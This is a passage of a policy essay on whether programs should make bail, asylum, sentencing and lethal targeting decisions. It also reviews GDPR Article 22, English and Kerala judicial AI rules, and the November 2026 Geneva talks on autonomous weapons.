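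Automatic release should be acceptable on all three views, as long as the program's releases are at least as safe as the judge's. It satisfies a constraint that protects defendants from losing their liberty to a machine. A court might still exclude domestic violence cases, because a wrong release can be fatal to the victim. But the exclusion could mean more reoffending, since Huq cites an estimate that an algorithm could halve it among those released in these cases. Giving the judge the program's prediction might achieve part of that reduction.

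The views diverge on automatic detention. A supporter of the better-decision argument should accept it if the program decides better than judges do, whereas Asaro should reject it regardless. This disagreement has little practical importance for now, because in the Wisconsin trial, following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made. A court that adopted such a tool for detention would therefore lose the human decision-maker without getting better decisions.

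### Asylum

A consistent machine might seem to offer a larger gain in asylum cases than anywhere else in the courts, because judges disagree so much about them. One judge grants 5% of claims and another grants 88%, and an applicant's chance of safety should not depend on which of them hears her case.

But consistency is the only gain that anyone can readily measure. Governments seldom find out what happened to the people they deported, and people allowed to stay never learn whether they would have been safe at home. That leaves the judges' own past decisions as the obvious material for training a program. A program trained on American decisions from mid-2026 would consistently refuse nearly everyone. The better-decision argument gives no basis for handing these cases to a program until someone finds a way to tell which decisions were right.

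The decision is also more personal than its legal form suggests. The question is whether the applicant would be in danger, not whether she deserves protection, but the answer often depends on whether the judge believes her. She may have to describe her own torture. Some people might find it easier to tell a machine, just as some prefer a robot to help them bathe. But an applicant who is told that her account is false has a strong reason to want a person to take responsibility for that judgment. An appeal can correct a wrong decision only if it comes before she is deported.

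A government could still automate some of the decisions to grant protection. States already protect whole categories of people without examining the danger each person faces, as the European Union did in 2022 for people fleeing the war in Ukraine, and a program could apply a rule like that. This would let in some people who would have failed an individual hearing, so whether it is good policy depends partly on how bad that is compared with sending a refugee back. A program could also reduce inconsistency between judges without deciding any cases itself. It would find refusals in cases that most of the judge's colleagues would have granted and send them to a second judge.

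### Prison sentences

The three views are hardest to reconcile in sentencing. A program could reduce the differences between judges, and the burglar would no longer serve four extra months because of the courtroom the clerk sent him to. But he would lose more than a small claims litigant, since a sentence is a judgment about him. An appeal court can shorten his time in prison but can't give back the months he has already served.

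Supporters of the better-decision argument have reason to want the program if it passes a fair test. But they have to choose the test first, and no experiment can show whether fourteen months is the correct sentence. Huq would exclude sentencing from automation because it is partly an ethical decision. Tasioulas can accept human judges even if their sentences are less sound overall. This seems reasonable when the difference is a few days per defendant, but much less so when it is a year. For now, a court could reduce noise by having the judge write down her own sentence, then showing her what the program and her colleagues would have given.

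The seriousness of the offence matters too. Many countries already fine drivers for speeding on the basis of a camera's reading, with little or no human judgment about the driver. The fine is small and carries little blame, the legislature has usually set the amount, and the driver can contest it in court. Few people think these fines violate anybody's dignity, so the objection to automated punishment must concern punishments that are severe or express serious condemnation.

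Automation can also become justified when the alternative is very bad. Suppose the burglar admits his crime but waits in jail for eighteen months before a judge is free to sentence him to fourteen months. He has spent four extra months in jail because the state insisted on a human judge. If a program could have sentenced him in his first week, with a human appeal available, it would be hard to tell him that he should have waited for the sake of his dignity. Until the state hires more judges, it should probably let the burglar choose the program, as long as the court doesn't hold a refusal against him.

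### Attacks on people

An autonomous weapon that spared civilians could do more good than any robot judge, but nobody has shown that one would. Removing the human is also a more complete loss than in court, because a soldier the weapon kills can't appeal, and nobody was in a position to notice a reason to spare him. The decision to kill him depends on his status rather than on what he deserves, and it can be difficult to tell whether a man with a rifle is fighting, surrendering or guarding livestock.

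All three views currently oppose using autonomous weapons to attack people where civilians live. Simpson and Müller, who are more open to the weapons than most philosophers, require them to expose civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and armies lack evidence that they do. Those who think the loss can be outweighed have no proven gain that would outweigh it, and those who hold a constraint don't need evidence about risk to object. If realistic trials showed that a weapon halved civilian deaths, the views would no longer agree, and only an absolutist could refuse to consider it.

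Weapons that attack ships and armoured vehicles are an intermediate case, since the sensors look for an object but the people inside it die. A sailor does not obviously have a weaker claim to a human decision than an infantryman. The better reason to treat the attacks differently is the practical one that a warship on the open sea is much easier to recognise than a soldier who is trying to surrender, and few civilians are nearby. Navies have also used homing torpedoes against ships for decades. Someone who weighs the loss of a human decision against the benefits can therefore permit some of these attacks, with limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. Someone who holds a strict constraint against machines targeting people would first have to explain why the crew don't count as targets.

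### Rules for courts and public agencies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, contains the right to a human decision that Huq criticised. It covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This test depends on the effects, so it doesn't matter whether the decision evaluates her or only applies a formula to her income.

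The article exempts from its ban automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. When a company relies on the contract or the person's agreement, that person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. For benefits and small claims, this is close to what the balance of gain and loss supports, which is a machine's decision with a human available afterwards. But the article itself would also let a country authorise robot judges for serious civil disputes. Criminal courts come under a separate directive, which also allows national laws to authorise automation.

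The word "solely" could let an organisation escape the rule by having somebody sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's score was an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it when refusing people. The same reasoning might apply to a program's answer if the judge always follows it.

Judges in England and Wales have set themselves a stricter rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in October, says that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case, or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. So the statement rules out both robot judges and human judges who adopt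 a program's answer without thinking about it. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes its requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

This line is the same for a dispute about a washing machine as for a murder. It is therefore stricter for small claims than the balance suggests, at least where people wait a long time for a hearing. It may still be sensible for now, because the judiciary's pilots have covered tasks such as transcribing hearings, summarising documents and building chronologies, and success at those is little evidence that a program can decide cases. Rose also quotes Sir Colin Birss, the judge who issued the statement, as wanting to ensure that civil justice remains accessible to individuals and small businesses. If human judges can't achieve that, his aim will be a reason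 to relax the rule.

The harder problem is whether judges can obey it. A judge who receives an AI summary of a 700-page file can verify it fully only by reading the file, which removes most of the benefit. If she trusts the summary, the program has selected the evidence she considers, which comes close to displacing her assessment of it. Davidovic makes the same criticism of military targeting. The statement at least acknowledges that checking takes work, since Scottish Legal News says the pilot projects also measured how much checking the tools required.

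India's court backlog makes the case for automation much stronger there, but judges have chosen a similar rule. In 2025 the High Court of Kerala issued a policy that forbids the state's district courts to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. The policy reserves these decisions for human judges, even though a claimant who has already waited ten years may never receive one.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

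Governments have not agreed on any comparable line for weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and had to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they should.

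The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the first day, said most members supported negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, while Jurist, a legal news service, also names the United States.

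The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide whether the text should be binding only after it has been drafted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are partly fair, because the experts now have a text to produce, but the states that prevented a treaty negotiation in 2026 can still block a treaty in 2028.

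The opponents' main legal argument is that the existing laws of war are enough. According to Jurist, Russia also raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper of its own, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed negotiations. The United States had long held that existing law is enough, and its working paper (United States, 2019) described that law as a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons.

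The United States has also made a version of the better-decision argument. Its 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, used armies' existing practice to identify ways the technology could spare civilians. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes a paper dated 4 November 2026, which says that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". The paper also says that nobody has established that the weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and proposes five more years of work on a non-binding text, which states could update more quickly as the technology changes.

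The claim about civilians is plausible, but it covers much more than autonomous weapons. A missile that steers itself towards a tank chosen by its operator has an autonomous function, and it probably endangers bystanders less than an unguided shell. That isn't evidence about a weapon that chooses which tank or person to attack. The American paper is right that autonomous weapons aren't inherently indiscriminate, since one that defends a ship against missiles need not be. But this supports a treaty that distinguishes between uses at least as well as it supports having no treaty.

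The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, and in a statement on the conference the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. Jurist quotes its call to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) said that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. For several years the organisation has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, with limits on the rest. Edwards reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asks for much the same prohibitions and would include weapons that target people in practice, even if their makers designed them for something else.

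This proposal matches the balance of gain and loss fairly well. It would allow automated missile defence, which all three views support, and forbid automated attacks on people, which none of them currently supports. Supporters of the better-decision argument could object that a permanent ban would stay in force even if the evidence changed. Negotiators could meet that objection by requiring states to review the ban after a fixed period, but armies may be unable to gather the evidence for that review once they have stopped using the weapons.

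States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, where no single country could block it, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Edwards cites figures from Stop Killer Robots showing that 130 countries support binding rules and only about a dozen oppose them. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, and a treaty they refused to join would not bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.
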